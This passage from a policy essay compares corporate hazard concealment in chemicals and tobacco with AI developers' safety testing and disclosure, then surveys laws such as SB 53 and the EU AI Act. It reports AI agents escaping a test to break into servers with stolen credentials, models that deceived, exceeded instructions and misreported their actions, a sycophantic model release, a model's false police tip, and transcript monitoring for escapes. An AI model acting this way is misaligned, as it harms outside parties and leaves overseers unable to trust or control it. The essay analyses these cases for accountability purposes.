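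### Which design removes the reward for ignorance

| Rule | What happens to a chemical that nobody has tested |
|---|---|
| The company must report what it knows | It sells the chemical and has nothing to report |
| The regulator must justify each test | It sells the chemical until the regulator has made its case |
| The company must supply data first | It cannot sell the chemical in quantity |
| The regulator assumes the worst | It can sell the chemical, but under strict limits until it shows they are unnecessary |

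Requiring safety data before sale does the most to remove the reward for not testing, because a company without data cannot sell its product. The gap in test data that the 1984 survey found between pesticides and unregulated chemicals supports this. Europe's experience suggests that regulators must also read the files companies submit and be able to stop sales when those files are deficient. Otherwise, companies can benefit from submitting bad research instead of none.

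Where a full set of tests is impractical, regulators can encourage research by assuming the worst about a chemical. EPA normally assumes that even the smallest dose of a carcinogen carries some risk. Wagner credits this with persuading chemical companies to fund research into how cancer develops. Almost any result would be better for them than that assumption. The approach depends on the regulator already having enough evidence to suspect the chemical.

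A legal duty to report what a company finds is still necessary, because tests before sale cannot reveal everything that happens afterwards. Standard rat studies would not have shown that PFOA was in the drinking water near DuPont's plant. DuPont learned this by sampling the water, and the residents needed to be told.

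## Which of these practices have counterparts in AI development

American federal law does not require companies to test AI models for dangers before releasing them, so AI developers are in roughly the position of chemical makers before 1976. They do test their models, and some publish alarming results, but in the United States both are still largely voluntary. The table gives the public evidence for each practice as of late 2026.

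| Practice | Public evidence at AI developers |
|---|---|
| Not testing | OpenAI admitted that it lacked one important test, but not that it had avoided it |
| Lawyers' control of research | A judge found probable cause at Meta, for research on social media |
| Stopping or withholding research | Alleged at Meta (social media) and OpenAI (economic effects) |
| Agreements of silence | Documented for OpenAI's departing staff until 2024; no known pact between companies |
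| Late or missing safety reports | Documented at Google and OpenAI |
| Claimed ignorance | No clear case about a hazard |
| Destroyed records | OpenAI deleted data that later mattered in copyright lawsuits; its reasons are in dispute |

Few lawsuits have yet opened AI developers' files, so a lack of public evidence tells us little about whether a practice occurs.

### Missing and hurried tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The company withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had not specifically tested for such flattery before release. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard tests and a trial with users looked good.

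It is therefore documented that OpenAI left out the test, but no public evidence suggests that it did so for fear of the result. The Syngenta slide on paraquat is much stronger evidence that a company avoided research, because it states the motive.

In 2024 the Washington Post reported a more serious allegation from OpenAI employees, that the company had squeezed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Even a well-run week of testing would probably miss a problem that emerges only after someone has talked to a chatbot for months.

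### Lawyers and research at Meta

The best evidence of lawyers controlling hazard research at an AI developer comes from Meta, though it concerns Facebook and Instagram rather than the company's AI models. The District of Columbia sued Meta over harm to teenagers' mental health and asked for documents that the company said were privileged. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, Judge Yvonne Williams found probable cause to apply the crime-fraud exception to privilege. She wrote that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up" and "limit" their research, specifically to limit the company's potential liability.

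Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. That may be true, but a lawyer can limit a study or soften its wording without deleting anything.

Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* reports that in July 2026 the District's highest court refused to overturn the order because Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to relief. That standard is demanding, so the judges did not have to decide whether Williams was right. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supported Meta's appeal, believes her ruling expanded the exception.

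Meta's use of privilege is also in dispute in California. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that a federal judge ordered the company to re-review its privilege claims on 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the shorthand for attorney-client privilege, but the hats are weak evidence because they may have been a joke.

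No public evidence shows lawyers editing research on AI models in this way. Several developers jointly fund outside safety research through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, somewhat as cigarette makers funded the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR), but no public evidence suggests that the developers' lawyers choose the projects.

### Research that stopped or stayed inside

Meta has also been accused of something similar to the closure of DeNoble's laboratory. In November 2025 Reuters described court filings about a 2020 study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filings, Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

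More of Meta's documents became public in October 2026. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that they show the company rebuffing its own staff's efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. They also record a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to declining mental health. As with the tobacco papers, the documents that opposing lawyers put forward may not be typical of the company's files.

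The allegation against OpenAI concerns research on jobs. Wired reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left after telling colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Others told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in an internal memo that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish on them. The allegation is hard to check because it is about a general reluctance more than any particular study.

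### Contracts that keep people quiet

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to disclose that it existed. After Vox revealed this in May 2024, the company apologised, said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and released former staff from the promise. *openai 8 the right to warn*, a commentary written soon afterwards, covers the aftermath and a letter calling for employees to have a way to act if AI companies endanger safety.

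No pact among AI developers like the one between chemical companies on vinyl chloride has come to light. OpenAI's promise could silence a person who knew about a hazard, but it was not an agreement between competitors. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities. This could help a company fix a problem that a rival found first. It could also leave several companies knowing of a danger that none of them reports, as happened with vinyl chloride in 1972, but there is no evidence that this has happened with AI.

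Contracts can also discourage outside testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers who deliberately provoke a model into bad behaviour risk losing their accounts or being sued, because terms of use meant to prevent misuse also forbid many of the acts their research requires. The paper proposes that companies promise not to punish good-faith research. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to cover some work on model safety.

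### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

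According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Korbak said OpenAI gave the way he communicated with METR as its reason for firing him. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

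OpenAI says an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the policies or identified the information, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

METR's report was already public when the dismissals happened, but they could still affect the next investigation if employees become more cautious about what they tell an outside evaluator. The three say they fear that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals has already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

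### Late or missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a model card or system card, a document describing a new model's safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but published the model's first card on 16 April. Google told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that the card would come when the model was generally available. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a safety commitment it had signed at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

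OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a "frontier" model, or one of the most advanced.

Both companies' delays or omissions are documented, and each company defended its own by pointing to how it had classified the release. An American drug company cannot avoid an FDA deadline by calling a drug experimental after it has gone on sale. But a company that publishes no model card may still have tested its model, and a three-week delay is short when some drug safety studies run years late. The same delay matters more for AI than it would for a drug, because a developer may replace a model within months.

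### Claimed ignorance

The clearest claim of ignorance by the head of an AI developer is about contracts. When Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements, chief executive Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to employees' shares but should have. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. These do not prove that he knew, because he may have signed them without reading the clause.

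AI companies have not always avoided measuring hazards. Purdue did not count reports of OxyContin abuse, so it could say that it did not know how common abuse was. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million of about 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, but OpenAI can no longer claim to have no idea how many such users it has. Families who blame ChatGPT for suicides have sued the company, which denies responsibility, and their lawyers can use the estimate.

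### Deleted training data

Authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement say it trained models on books from a pirate library. OpenAI deleted two collections of those books in 2022, before the lawsuits began. The Hollywood Reporter wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI first told the court it had deleted the collections because it no longer used them, and later claimed its reasons were privileged. Federal magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over internal messages about the deletion. OpenAI said it disagreed with the order and would appeal.

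The dispute raises the same question as *McCabe*, whether a company that may expect a lawsuit can discard its records before anyone sues. But the dispute is about copying, not harm to users. There is no public evidence that an AI developer has destroyed research on the dangers of its models.

### Developers that published bad news

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It also went beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) adds that the model did not always accurately report what it had done.

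OpenAI did the opposite of what Philip Morris did with DeNoble's rats. It looked for a problem, found one, gave up a product and told the press. A developer that gives up one model can train another, so it loses less than Philip Morris would have lost by giving up cigarettes. But OpenAI could have released the model and said nothing.

Anthropic, another leading developer, has published several reports of its Claude models breaking into real computer systems or misusing websites during tests or internal use. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found these incidents. It first searched about 141,000 test transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and found three cases of unauthorised access. While collecting material for METR, it found a fourth case in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million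 transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found no other case as serious.

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since built a detector that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

A less serious case shows what Anthropic's searches could miss. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, which was generating and carrying out example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the police system marked as spam. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

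Anthropic explained that its instructions had forbidden Claude to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. It published the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), two days after telling the police, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It considered the real-world impact of this and similar cases minimal.

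The police waited 81 days to learn of the tip, and Anthropic itself did not know about it for the first 72. A stricter duty to tell could have shortened the wait by at most nine days. The other 72 depended on how soon Anthropic looked at its own records. The asbestos makers in *Borel* would have had to commission research to learn what their product did to insulation workers, but an AI developer may already have the evidence in a transcript that nobody has read. A court deciding what the developer should have known could therefore ask what a reasonable search would have found.

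### Where the comparison fails

Outsiders can test many AI models as soon as they are released, and an experiment can take hours, whereas some cancers take decades to appear. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, some of which affected real people and organisations. Once the institute published this in August 2026, Anthropic could not have suppressed the finding. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October.

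Outside scientists could always buy cigarettes and test them, as they can now test released AI models, so the two cases differ less than they seem to. Those scientists lacked the tobacco companies' internal evidence, and outsiders still lack much of the equivalent evidence about AI. The institute tested Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Ordinary customers cannot switch those safeguards off. They also cannot read transcripts from a developer's internal use or test an unreleased model without the company's permission.

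Some secrecy about AI also protects people. Nobody could have used Philip Morris's unpublished sidestream smoke results to make smoke more harmful, but a full account of how a model broke into a server could help criminals repeat it. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly for this reason and partly at their request. This argument justifies withholding the method from the public, but not hiding the existence of the problem from a regulator.

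The largest harms feared from AI, such as an attack with an AI-designed disease or the loss of human control over AI, have not happened, so developers cannot be hiding records of them. By the time Goodrich came forward about vinyl chloride, workers had died, and anyone with the death records could count them. AI developers may have evidence that a model could cause a disaster or that it behaves badly in tests, but experts disagree about how well this evidence predicts events outside the laboratory. This makes it harder to say what a developer knew than what the vinyl chloride makers knew about tumours at 250 ppm.

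An AI company can also benefit from publishing bad news about its models. A report that a model can break into computers is a warning, but it also advertises the model's capability to customers and investors. The cigarette makers had no such reason to publish DeNoble's work. It is therefore risky to treat frightening disclosures as proof of general candour, though the advertising value of bad news hardly explains Anthropic's report of a false tip to the police.

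### Which legal responses carry over

Courts can already use several of the responses from the older cases. Discovery applies to AI developers, as the copyright lawsuits show, and the ruling against Meta indicates that the crime-fraud exception can apply to a technology company's research. Settlements can also be large. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that in August 2026 a judge approved a $17.1 billion deal between Meta and 29 states, which had accused the company of hiding social media's harms to young people.

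These responses mostly take effect after someone has been harmed and has sued. New laws and proposals could apply earlier, but they differ in whether they require a company to investigate hazards or only to report what it already knows.

| Rule or proposal | Duty to find out | Duty to tell |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Only as far as the company's own published plan requires | Yes |
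| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Federal Trade Commission demands, 2026 | No, but a company needs evidence for its safety claims | Yes, to the commission |
| Amodei's proposals of November 2026 | Yes, with outside testing | Outside evaluators would see the evidence |

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months or so, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

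The law sets no minimum tests, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. But it makes those promises enforceable, unlike the ones cigarette makers made in their Frank Statement of 1954. It would also have made Google's three-week delay harder to defend, although a company could argue that an experimental release is exempt because its main purpose is to evaluate the model. A company may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must explain any omissions and keep the full text for five years.

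Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, so the deadline doesn't apply to incidents a company misses because it never searches its transcripts. The definition of an incident also leaves out most of the cases above. The false tip doesn't count because it injured nobody, and deception counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

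SB 53 protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list independent evaluators such as METR among those recipients, so it would not clearly protect a researcher in Korbak's position. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of revenue for a company with annual sales of $20 billion.

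The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using up-to-date methods, try to provoke them into dangerous behaviour, and document the results. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, and track and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

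The Commission can test a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model. As with the EU's chemicals law, much will depend on whether officials read the files and act on bad ones.

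The Federal Trade Commission has no AI-specific law to enforce. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the commission is investigating whether the two companies broke consumer protection law. The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

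Such a demand yields only what a company already has. But the commission has long required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, so a developer that advertises a model as safe for children needs evidence that it is. Under the same principle, Purdue would have needed evidence before telling doctors that OxyContin was less prone to abuse. A company that makes no claim about a hazard still has no duty to study it, just as the Master Settlement Agreement did not require cigarette makers to do research.

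In September 2026 the heads of leading technology companies also signed what President Trump called a "constitution" for policing themselves. According to ABC News, he described it as "morally binding". A morally binding promise is a weaker commitment than a plan under SB 53.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would require companies to investigate the risks of their models and would give outsiders access to evidence they cannot get by testing released models.

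David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic could bear the cost of such rules more easily than a small competitor. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by limiting the duties to the largest developers, as SB 53 largely does, and by barring companies from choosing their own evaluators.
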